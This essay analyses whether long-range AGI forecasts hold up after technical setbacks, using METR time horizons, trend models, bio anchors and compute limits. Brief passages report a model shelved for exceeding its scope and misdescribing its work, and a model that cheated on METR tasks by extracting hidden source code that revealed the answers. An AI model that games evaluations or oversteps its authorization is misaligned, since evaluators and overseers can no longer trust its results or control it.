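# Are long-range AGI forecasts robust to near-term technical setbacks?

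## What long-range AGI forecasts predict and what counts as a setback

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at or above human level. Forecasts of when it will arrive influence government policy, investment and the plans of AI companies, and many extend a decade or more ahead. The technology advances unevenly. A new model disappoints, a training method stops producing improvements, or a problem that researchers hoped to have solved by now stays open. How much a setback like these should change a forecast for the 2040s depends on what the forecaster predicted and on the kind of setback.

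### Timelines

People in the field call a forecast of AGI's arrival a timeline. A carefully stated timeline is a probability distribution over possible years, and its median is the year by which the forecaster gives AGI even odds of having arrived. People quote only the median because one number is easy to repeat, which leaves out the spread. Two forecasters may both have a median of 2040, but one may be nearly sure AGI will arrive between 2035 and 2045 while the other allows for anything from 2028 to 2100. The same bad news could reasonably change their forecasts by very different amounts.

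"AGI by 2040" and "AGI in 2040" are different claims. Suppose that from the start of 2027 AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, given that it has not arrived yet (a hazard rate of 5%). The chance that it arrives by the end of 2040 is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%. The chance that it arrives in 2040 is 0.95¹³ × 0.05, or about 2.6%, because thirteen years must first pass without it. A forecaster whose median is 2040 therefore does not expect anything in particular to happen that year.

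In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked 2,778 AI researchers for three pairs of a year and a probability. They fitted a smooth rising curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. For one version of human-level AI, the average reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. The researchers answered in autumn 2023, so those dates were about four and twenty-four years away. A two-year stall would take up half of the time to the 10% date but only a twelfth of the time to the median, so the early date can be fragile even if the median is robust.

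### The target

Grace and colleagues asked about a version of human-level AI called "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They also asked about "full automation of labor", which comes when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people. For both questions, they told respondents to think about feasibility and ignore adoption. The median forecast was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for full automation of labor, even though the two sound like nearly the same event.

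With a gap that large, whether a forecast is robust depends on which forecast is meant. For example, a few years of stalled progress in robotics would directly affect the forecast date for automating every occupation, including electricians and surgeons, but would hardly matter to a forecast of AI that does most cognitive work.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) collect eight definitions in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND. One is performing most economically valuable work at or above human level, close to the wording in the charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Another requires matching the best human professionals in virtually every cognitive task. "Transformative AI" is defined by its effect, an economic or social change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, rather than by its abilities. A psychological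 definition is based on scores in ten domains of human cognition; GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with long-term memory among the worst gaps. A failure to improve memory necessarily holds back AGI under the psychological definition, because memory is part of the score, but under the economic definition it does so only if the work can't be done without better memory.

Sarma and colleagues also distinguish three events that people treat as one. First, a capability exists, usually inside the company that built it. Then products and workflows come to use it widely. Finally, it begins to change productivity, labour markets or security on a large scale. These events can be decades apart. American factories began to electrify two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector, though software spreads much faster than electrical wiring. So a computer scientist who predicts AGI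 by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

Some forecasts are conditional. The question about high-level machine intelligence included the assumption that science would continue "without major negative disruption", so a war or a ban on AI research that delayed AGI by twenty years would not count against respondents' answers. Such conditions do not exclude the technical setbacks considered here.

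### How forecasters measure progress

To say that progress has stalled, one needs something that was moving. Four terms come up again and again.

Pretraining is the first stage of training a language model, in which it learns to predict a very large body of text, piece by piece. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model then predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each piece that actually came next, averaged over the whole text. A model that gave the right continuation a probability of one quarter every time would have a loss of ln 4, about 1.39. Its perplexity would be 4, meaning that it does as well as someone guessing among four equally likely options. Log-perplexity is thus another name for the loss, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, treats the two as essentially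 one measure.

A loss figure depends on the text used to measure it. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, explains that OpenAI's published series covers 13 models tested on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Another company's figure, measured on different text, would not be comparable.

After pretraining comes reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the model for good results. Reasoning training is the part that rewards it for reaching checkable answers, for instance in mathematics or code, through long chains of steps. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose pretraining losses were roughly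 equal but whose capability scores were 127 and 149. Pretraining loss alone would not have shown this gain, much of which Lorica credits to reinforcement learning.

An AI's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs each model about eight times on each task and times skilled people on the same tasks. It then fits an S-shaped curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%.

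OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of about 110 minutes, meaning that it succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a person that long. By then, the best models' horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. By the end of 2025, according to Sarma and colleagues, METR put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours, above the trend line. METR has since enlarged the set of tasks, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so figures are comparable only within the same version.

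A single benchmark stops measuring progress once the best models score close to 100%. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks into one scale. Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI. Epoch AI found that after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the top ECI score rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training.

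### Delay, slowdown and ceiling

A setback is a technical result worse than the forecaster expected. It can take three forms, which have very different effects on the forecast date. For example, if AGI is 100 points away on some scale and progress is 5 points a year, AGI is 20 years away.

- In a *delay*, progress stops for a while and then resumes at the old rate. If it stops for two years, AGI is 22 years off.
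- In a *slowdown*, progress continues at a lasting lower rate. At 2.5 points a year, AGI is 40 years off.
- At a *ceiling*, the method stops improving until something new is found. If that happens 30 points along, the old trend gives no date at all, and the forecast becomes a guess about how long the search will take.

These setbacks look alike at first, so a forecaster who wants to react early has to do so before the data show which one is happening. In the first flat year, a delay and a ceiling produce the same data. A slowdown is also hard to spot because the measurements are noisy. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's o1-mini an ECI of 136.6, with a 90% interval from about 133 to 138. If a trend of 6 points a year fell to 3, the shortfall after six months would be 1.5 points, well inside that interval. After three years it would be 9 points and hard to miss.

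To check whether AI progress had changed pace, Epoch AI fitted several candidate curves to past results and compared how well each predicted data it had not been fitted to. Three of four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The method is sensible and would also detect a slowdown, but only with results from after the slowdown began.

Pretraining loss is also hard to interpret because it has a floor, since no model can predict text perfectly, and nobody knows where that floor is. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists this among the measure's problems. A flattening curve might mean that a method has stopped yielding gains or that little is left to predict. Some stalls can be classified only in hindsight. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum commenter gw (2026) reads OpenAI's sharp improvement in 2026 as the company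 catching up after two years of failed attempts to scale up pretraining, which would make the earlier standstill a delay.

In a smaller case that is already over, OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it described its work to users (Milwaukee Sun, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. By the company's own figures, the new model beat the earlier GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost (Rojas, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, 2026).

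Customers waited two to seven weeks longer than planned, which is negligible for a forecast with a median in the 2040s. But in September, outsiders could not have known the delay would be so short. For all they knew, models this capable had become harder to keep within bounds, and every later release would take longer too. The effect on a forecast also depends on which event it predicts. GPT-6.1 Astra already existed inside OpenAI when the company shelved it, so the decision delayed deployment but had much less effect, if any, on when the capability first existed.

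### What "robust" means

A forecast is robust to a setback if a rational person would revise it only slightly after learning of the setback. The size of the revision should depend on how much more likely the setback is if AGI is far off than if it is near.

Suppose a forecaster gives even odds to AGI by 2040, and then a leading method stalls for a year. If she thinks such stalls happen in 60% of the futures where AGI arrives by 2040 and in 80% of the others, her estimate should fall from 50% to about 43%. If she thinks they happen in only 10% of the early-AGI futures, and still in 80% of the others, it should fall to about 11%. The same stall has different effects because the two cases assume different views of how progress works, and most disagreement about setbacks comes from differences in those views.

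A forecaster who doesn't revise after a setback may have good reason or may just be stubborn. Suppose two people both leave their median forecast for AGI at 2045 after a bad year, one because she had already expected about one bad year in five, and the other because he would have left it there whatever happened. We can tell them apart by asking beforehand what result would change their minds, and by checking whether they revise their forecasts after good news. Even the first forecaster should reconsider after enough bad years. If bad years are independent, her estimate implies that three in a row have about a 1 in 125 chance, so after three she should suspect that the estimate was wrong.

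A forecast can also be robust just because it is vague. A forecaster who spreads her probability evenly from 2030 to 2200 will seldom have to revise it much.

There are four main views on whether long-range AGI forecasts are robust in this sense. The first is that setbacks average out, because when some methods stall, others take over and the long-term trend continues. The second is that the trend will continue only while its inputs keep growing. These inputs are computing power, money, researchers, data and, increasingly, the work of AI systems themselves. The third is that the date of AGI depends on a handful of unsolved research problems, and steady progress elsewhere does not bring it closer. The fourth is that no forecast at this range has proved reliable, so a median forecast that does not change after a setback may have been wrong all along.

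## The view that setbacks average out over a long trend

Forecasters who extrapolate trends are usually not worried by a disappointing year. They track an aggregate measure, such as computing power per dollar or a combined benchmark score, to which hundreds of research groups contribute. Some of those groups fail every year, but as long as they fail for different reasons, others will usually do better than expected at the same time, and the measure will stay close to its trend.

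Suppose progress comes from ten equally important lines of research, and each has a 30% chance of stalling in any year. On average, seven advance each year. In about one year in ten only five do, but the yearly average over a decade has about a 95% chance of falling between 6.1 and 7.9. The chance that all ten stall in the same year is about six in a million. A forecast based on this field's past progress also already accounts for stalls, because an average of three lines stalled each year, so three stalls next year are no reason to lower it.

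Stalls average out only if they are independent. If a shortage of chips or money can stop all ten lines at once, having ten of them doesn't protect against that shortage.

Progress with a single method often follows an S-curve, slow at first, then fast, then leveling off as the method nears its limits. If a new method starts its steep climb as the old one flattens, overall progress can stay steady. The standard example is Moore's law, Gordon Moore's prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. For decades, much of the gain in computer speed came from raising the clock speed, the number of cycles a processor runs each second. Around 2005, clock speeds stopped rising at three to four gigahertz because faster chips overheated. Transistor counts kept growing, and chip makers used the extra transistors to put several processor cores on one chip. Makers of graphics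 chips fitted thousands of simple cores, which turned out to suit neural networks very well.

Clock speed leveled off while transistor counts kept growing as before. Extra cores only partly made up for this, because programmers had to rewrite software to use many cores at once, and programs that couldn't split their work gained much less from each new generation of chips.

### The random walk with drift

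*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) tests how steady such trends are, using cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to polyester, milk and Japanese beer. Farmer and Lafond kept the 53 technologies whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For each technology and each possible starting year, they fitted a trend to the previous five yearly changes, forecast costs up to twenty years ahead, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to score.

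Their model is a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, so a steady percentage fall plots as a straight line. The drift μ is the average yearly change, and n(t) is that year's random shock, with mean zero and standard deviation K. Each year starts where the last one ended.

The more traditional model fits a fixed line, y(t) = y(0) + μt + e(t), and treats each year's departure from it as temporary. A technology that has a bad year should therefore be back on the line the next year, whereas under the random walk the setback persists. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave better forecasts on average, especially a few years ahead.

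The phrase "setbacks average out" is a bit misleading, because in the random walk a bad year causes a lasting delay. Future shocks average out only in the sense that good ones are as likely as bad ones, so the best guess for their sum is zero. The uncertainty around that guess grows with every year added to the forecast.

A forecast made τ years ahead from m years of data can go wrong in two ways. First, the τ shocks still to come add up to something other than zero. They are independent, so their variances add, giving K²τ. Second, the forecaster has estimated the drift from only m yearly changes. That estimate has a variance of K²/m, and the forecast multiplies the error by τ, which gives K²τ²/m. Together:

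forecast variance = K²(τ + τ²/m)

If the forecaster also estimates K from the same m years, the expected squared error relative to that estimate is larger by a factor of (m−1)/(m−3). The factor is 1.5 with seven years of data and 1.04 with fifty.

Farmer and Lafond's 38 years of transistor data show costs falling by 0.50 a year on the log scale, or about 39%, with a K of 0.24. With these values, the formula gives a twenty-year forecast a standard deviation of 1.33, which equals about 2.7 years of average progress. One could therefore usually predict twenty years ahead, to within about three years, when transistors would reach a given price. With only seven years of data, the standard deviation would equal 4.2 years of progress, or just over five after allowing for the uncertainty in K.

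Most fast-improving technologies progressed less steadily. Across the 53 technologies, K rose by about 0.76 for each unit of yearly improvement, so in a fast-moving field a typical bad year cancels about three quarters of a year's progress. Bad years also tended to cluster, so Farmer and Lafond extended the model to carry part of each shock over into the next year. If half carries over, a 10-point shortfall this year adds an expected 5-point shortfall next year.

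This is good evidence that trends survive ordinary bad luck, but weaker evidence that any particular trend will survive, because the test left out 13 technologies. One was nuclear electricity, whose costs generally rose by a factor of two or three. Farmer and Lafond chose which technologies to keep by looking at each one's full record, which a forecaster in 1960 could not have done. The 53 they kept do include several whose trends changed abruptly, and these breaks were not large or common enough to make the forecasts useless. But the test mostly shows how well one can predict a technology that is already known to keep improving.

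Extrapolating from production instead of time would not have helped much. Under Wright's law, costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, however long that takes. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts made this way with forecasts based on time, and reports that in the vast majority of cases their errors had the same sign and a similar size.

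### What one bad year does to the forecast

The same model gives the amount by which a forecaster should revise after a setback. The forecast for τ years ahead is today's level plus τ times the estimated drift, and the estimated drift is the average of the last m yearly changes. Suppose the latest year falls short of the trend by σ. Today's level is lower by σ. The average of m changes is lower by σ/m, and the forecast multiplies that by τ. The total revision is

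σ + τσ/m = σ(1 + τ/m)

The first σ of the revision is the delay. The rest arises because the forecaster now suspects that the bad year is part of a slowdown, with a lower underlying rate than they had thought. For a forecast ten years ahead, the revision is 2.4σ with seven years of data, and more than half of that comes from the suspected slowdown. With fifty years of data, the revision is only 1.2σ.

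The view is weaker when the trend is short. Records of computing hardware go back more than fifty years, so one bad year should hardly change the trend. METR's time-horizon series begins only in 2019, so someone who extends it twenty years ahead should move the forecast, up or down, by nearly four times the size of each year's surprise.

### METR's time horizon

That short series is still one of the curves that AGI forecasters extend most often. METR draws its tasks from two established collections, RE-Bench and HCAST, and a set of shorter software problems. It hires professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average to do the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts. They are new to the code, so a "two-hour task" is one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours, and that someone who knew the code would finish faster.

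A 50% success rate also hides a lot of variation. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR uses an exponential because it fit the data up to March 2025 far better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. METR has not adopted an S-curve because it had seen no sign of slowing, and because the left half of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so tiny changes in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. That is a sensible reason not to publish a ceiling, but it also means that a good exponential fit is hardly any evidence against a future ceiling.

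*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimates that the horizon's doubling time fell from 185 days in 2024 to 135 days in 2025, compared with seven months over the long run. Greenblatt had seen fairly strong arguments that the horizon might reach eight hours by August, and it fell well short. Progress in those months was therefore a setback relative to that possibility, even though it was faster than the long-run trend.

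Suppose a forecaster wants to know when the horizon will grow from 16 hours to about 2,000 hours, roughly a working year. That takes seven doublings, or 28 months at four months each. The table compares this with a milestone twenty years away on the same trend.

| What happens | 16 hours to 2,000 hours | A milestone 20 years away |
|---|---|---|
| The trend continues | 28 months | 20 years |
| Progress stops for one year, then resumes | 40 months | 21 years |
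| The doubling time lengthens from 4 to 7 months | 49 months | 35 years |

People who say that setbacks average out are nearly always thinking of delays. Long-range forecasts are very robust to delays, but they are very sensitive to slowdowns.

There was no slowdown on this measure in 2026. In January, Cotra predicted that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40 (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). METR soon measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, up from five for a model released ten weeks earlier, and by March Cotra thought her forecast was much too low. But METR had too few very long tasks for a precise estimate, and the 95% interval was 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

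Models then began to cheat more. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored the runs in which it cheated.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), published in November, reports METR's results on a new set of tasks and warns that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a model would be able to finish tasks that take a person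 2,000 hours some 20 months after GPT-6 Astra. Most of the human times behind the new figures are estimates.

METR also added tasks that a computer cannot check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had models design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving at this kind of work. According to Faisal, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. There are still too few tasks of this kind to fit a trend.

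This mismeasurement matters less to a forecast than one might think if it affects only the level of the curve. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, which would shift the 28 months by about three. The horizon estimates were much less certain, and a plausible systematic error could change them by a factor of 2.3, but that is only 1.2 doublings, or about five months. The analysis could not rule out that METR's stronger human testers tended to get the harder tasks, which would bias the doubling time.

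The doublings may not be equal steps in difficulty, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that difficulty for an AI barely rises as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a factor of ten. Some of the rapid growth over that range was probably an artefact, but the later doublings, which came even faster, were not.

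Benchmark results also differ from performance on ordinary work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model in METR's original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of its tasks, which METR considered closer to real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR's chart with internal data from OpenAI and Google on the tasks their staff give to AI. At an 80% success rate, the time horizons extrapolated from the chart were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

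For a long-range forecast, the rate of improvement on real work matters much more than the factor of 33. That factor is about five doublings, so if performance on real work improves as fast as performance on the benchmark, it lags by 20 months. METR found similar exponential growth in several other domains at different absolute levels, which is consistent with this. Naam's more damaging claim is that OpenAI's internal horizon has grown far more slowly than the extrapolations. If so, the lag keeps widening, and the benchmark can't be used to predict when AI will reach a given level on real work. His evidence on growth covers only June to October 2026, so it is too early to tell.

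### Moravec and Kurzweil

Two writers in the 1980s and 1990s forecast human-level AI from the price of hardware. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer would need about ten trillion operations a second to match a human brain. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by 2010 and personal computers by 2030. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil put the brain at about twenty thousand trillion calculations a second. He predicted that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test by convincing people in conversation that it is human.

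Much of AI research went badly in these years. The market for expert systems, programs made of hand-written rules, collapsed in the late 1980s. Japan's Fifth Generation computer project ended in the early 1990s far short of its aims. Hardware kept improving regardless. Supercomputers passed Moravec's figure by 2002, and a graphics card costing under $1,000 did so in 2017, both ahead of his schedule.

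The hardware trend thus held, but when a machine reached Moravec's ten trillion operations a second in 2002, nobody knew how to make it think. Moravec had extrapolated computing power and assumed that intelligence would follow. A defender can reply that researchers needed hardware cheap enough to experiment on, and that neural networks took off once graphics cards provided it. Moravec's date of 2030 for personal computers looks more plausible now than it did in 2002.

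Kurzweil has kept to his 2029 forecast for human-level AI for more than a quarter of a century. His confidence may be well founded, or he may just be stubborn, and his other forecasts don't settle which. *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, the 1999 book in which he gave that date, also wrongly predicted that by 2009 people would create most of their text by dictating to computers.

Moravec's and Kurzweil's estimates of the brain's computing power also differed by a factor of 2,000. That is eleven doublings, or 16 to 22 years of progress if hardware performance doubles every 18 to 24 months, so a two-year stall in chip making is small by comparison.

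### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra handled that uncertainty more carefully in her 2020 biological anchors report. Nobody knew how much computation it would take to train an AGI, so she first made several guesses from biology, the anchors of the title. Some started from the computing capacity of the human brain and varied the length of the tasks the AI would have to learn to plan. One started from all the computation done by animal brains over the course of evolution. She combined the guesses into a weighted average.

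Next she projected how much "effective" computation AI developers would have each year by multiplying their spending, the computation each dollar would buy, and the efficiency of their algorithms. AGI becomes affordable when this supply reaches the requirement. Her median date was about 2050; the retrospective essay *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives 2053.

By 2026 that looked late to most people in the field, mainly because Cotra had expected effective computation to grow only about 3.6-fold a year. A 2025 review by John Crox, using measurements by Epoch AI, put the real figure at 10.7. The strange anchors mattered less because the high and low ones roughly cancelled out. By the essay's estimate, keeping only the most plausible one would barely change the result.

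Almost all of the gap came from algorithms. Cotra relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program had halved about every 16 months. She suspected that progress towards AGI would be slower and settled on about 30% a year. The measured rate was about 200% a year. Matching an old program was an easy task on which researchers had already made the obvious savings, while many savings remained at the frontier. Cotra had acknowledged the weakness, writing, "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends."

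A rough calculation shows why the error in the growth rate mattered so much. Suppose AGI needs twelve orders of magnitude more effective computation than developers had in 2020. That would take about 21.6 years if effective computation grew 3.6-fold a year, but 11.7 years if it grew 10.7-fold. Using the mistaken lower rate therefore adds about ten years to the forecast, whereas a two-year halt in all AI progress would add only two. Cotra let her growth rates change over time, so her actual dates differ. Crox found a similar effect when he put the measured rates into a later model of the same kind by the researcher Tom Davidson, which moved its median from 2043 to 2030.

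AGI hasn't arrived, so nobody knows how far off the 2053 forecast was. But the growth forecast was certainly wrong, and Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance of AGI by the dates that are now typical median forecasts. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had warned that the model was overconfident because it used single values for quantities like algorithmic progress. Using ranges would have accounted for the possibility that those values were much too high or too low.

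Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of Cotra's critics, made an argument much like the one about stacked S-curves. He thought AGI would come before 2050, either because deep learning succeeded quickly or because it disappointed and researchers found something better. If he is right, a failure of the leading method would delay AGI only by the time it takes to find a replacement. Deep learning has not failed, so the second route is still untested. The optimism about replacements is therefore based on cases like computer chips, where engineers already had several other ways to use more transistors.

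### A curve does not explain itself

The most serious objection to this approach is that a straight line on a logarithmic chart shows steady growth but not its cause. A forecaster extending the trend in clock speeds in 2003 had three decades of excellent data. From that data, the random-walk formula would have given a confident but badly wrong forecast for 2013. Chip engineers had a better chance of predicting the slowdown because they knew how much heat their chips produced.

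Farmer and Lafond reply that costs rise or fall in a given year for reasons specific to each technology, but that long-term trends are still consistent enough to forecast without knowing those reasons. Experts who do know them can be badly wrong. For several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three. Experts may copy one another or have a stake in the answer, and their past accuracy is hard to check. Farmer and Lafond recommend using trend lines alongside expert judgment rather than replacing it.

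The other reply is that clock speed was the wrong curve because it tracked a single method, and a forecast based on transistor counts would have held up. This is partly right, but it concedes part of the original claim, because a forecaster in 2003 had to understand much about how chips work to know which curve to follow. Cotra's report shows that understanding the causes doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast either. She broke progress into its causes and got two of them nearly right, but the one she had studied least put her forecast off by a decade or more.

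I would put more weight on the trend than its critics do when the setback is an ordinary bad year, but much less when there is a specific reason to think that whatever drives the trend is running out. In AI, the obvious drivers that could run out are computing power and funding, which have been growing far faster than the world economy.

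## The view that the trend holds only while its inputs keep growing

In March 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd estimated that the computing power behind leading AI models was growing more than fourfold a year. The best chips improved by only about 35% a year, so most of that growth came from spending. A company that wants four times the computing power from chips 1.35 times as good has to buy about three times as many.

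Spending can't triple every year for long. At that rate, the cost of a training run would grow from $1 billion to $10 billion in about two years, $100 billion in about four and $1 trillion in a little over six. Todd thought companies like Google, Microsoft and Meta could afford $10 billion, since they earned $50 billion to $100 billion a year in profit. None of them could pay for a $1 trillion run out of profits like these.

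On this view, AI companies sustain the trend by using up money, chips and researchers far faster than the rest of the economy can supply them. Todd expected the growth to last until 2028 and perhaps until 2032, with limits starting to take effect around 2030. He concluded that either AGI arrives by about then or progress probably slows a great deal, though he allowed for outcomes in between.

The slowdown could be severe even if nobody cut spending. Computing power that grows fourfold a year increases a thousandfold in five years. If spending levelled off and only the chips improved, the same increase would take 23 years. Better algorithms would still help, and Todd estimated that they cut the computation needed for a given result tenfold every two years. But researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which also take computing power, and the field has kept up its pace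 partly by hiring more people each year.

### What a stall costs when time is limited

Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each year from 2027 to 2032, while the inputs grow quickly, and a 2% chance in each year after that. The chance that it arrives by the end of 2040 is 1 − 0.9⁶ × 0.98⁸, or about 55%. If progress stalls for three of the six years of fast growth, and AGI can't arrive in those three, the chance falls to 1 − 0.9³ × 0.98⁸, or about 38%.

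If the chance of AGI were a constant 10% each year, the same stall would reduce the total chance only from 77% to 69%. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the yearly chance.

| Yearly chance of AGI | Stall | Chance by end of 2040 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% throughout | None | 77% | 2033 |
| 10% throughout | Three years | 69% | 2036 |
| 10% to 2032, then 2% | None | 55% | 2035 |
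| 10% to 2032, then 2% | Three years, and the good years still end in 2032 | 38% | 2051 |
| 10% to 2032, then 2% | Three years, and the good years last until 2035 instead | 52% | 2038 |

The same three-year stall delays the median by three years if the yearly chance of AGI is constant, but by sixteen years if the period of higher yearly chance still ends on schedule.

In the last row, the stall does little harm because the inputs are saved until it ends. If a shortage of chips halts progress, for example, companies may still have most of their money when the chips arrive. But if they keep tripling their spending for three years and make no progress, they will reach the limit just as soon, with less to show for it. So a forecaster who holds this view should check what happened to the inputs during a bad year as well as to the benchmarks.

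The result also depends on how much progress slows afterwards. If the yearly chance fell to 5% instead of 2%, the stall would cut the total from 65% to 52%, a somewhat smaller loss.

### Erdil's slower growth

In 2025 the researcher Ege Erdil also argued that growth in inputs would slow, but he didn't expect a deadline around 2030. His median forecast was that all remote work would be automated in about twenty years.

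Erdil used the revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to measure AI's growth. He estimated that remote work pays roughly $20 trillion a year in wages worldwide, and asked when Nvidia's revenue would reach that figure. Extending its recent exponential growth gave seven to eight years. Erdil thought this too fast, because industries that grow so quickly usually slow down. Internet companies' revenue, for example, doubled every year in the 1990s, and then its growth slowed about tenfold. He preferred a curve on which the growth rate falls by around 30% each time revenue doubles.

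Nvidia's latest results show how much depends on that assumption. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026) reports quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, double that of a year earlier. That is about $463 billion a year, or 5.4 doublings short of $20 trillion. At one doubling a year, Nvidia would reach $20 trillion in 2032. If each doubling took longer than the last by Erdil's rule, it would take about twenty years. The slowdown he expected had not yet appeared in Nvidia's revenue, but one more fast year doesn't refute him, since even the internet companies had ten years of fast growth.

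A chip maker's revenue is also an odd measure of automation, because companies could spend $20 trillion on chips without automating the work, or automate it for much less.

Erdil's forecast is more robust to a bad year than Todd's because he had already assumed that growth would weaken. He put the chance of full automation of remote work within ten years at about 30%. He thought it would probably take longer, and he still expected a lot of progress in that later period, when Todd's argument implies slow progress. He thought AI would first automate much of the economy, which would then pay for more chips, data and research.

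### How much a compute slowdown would delay

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimate how slower compute growth would affect METR's time horizon. In their model, the horizon depends on training compute and algorithms, and investment in compute also produces better algorithms. Both the horizon and training compute grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. From this they derive that growth in one is proportional to growth in the other, so if compute grows half as fast, the horizon takes twice as long to double. Using OpenAI's projection of its own future compute, they estimate that AI would reach a one-month horizon at an 80% success rate seven years later than a simple extrapolation of the trend suggests.

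Seven years is a large delay for a milestone that many people expect soon. But compute, money and research staff all grew steadily over the same period, so we can't tell from that period which mattered most. The model also assumes that AI systems won't speed up research without a matching increase in compute.

Recent evidence is mixed. Early in 2026 the forum post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* noted that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Its reason was that reasoning training began with a tiny share of developers' compute, and that share could not keep growing so fast. Raising the share from 1% to 50% multiplies the compute for reasoning training by fifty, on top of any growth in total compute, but after that the share can at most double. In November METR reported a doubling time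 of 3.6 months, which still amounts to tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not arrived by then.

Training compute also seems to have mattered less in 2026 than the fourfold trend would suggest. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often far less, according to the Chinese outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵. Three years of fourfold annual growth would bring that to about 1.3 × 10²⁷, more than ten times McCandlish's upper figure.

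This weakens the claim that each advance needs a much bigger training run. But McCandlish's figure covers only single training runs. It leaves out the compute Anthropic uses for experiments and for running Claude as a research assistant, both of which may have grown enormously.

### When disappointment cuts the inputs

A setback can also reduce the money available for later research. Investors and governments fund AI because they expect results, and they may cut funding if the results disappoint them. Those cuts would slow progress further, including in work that was going well.

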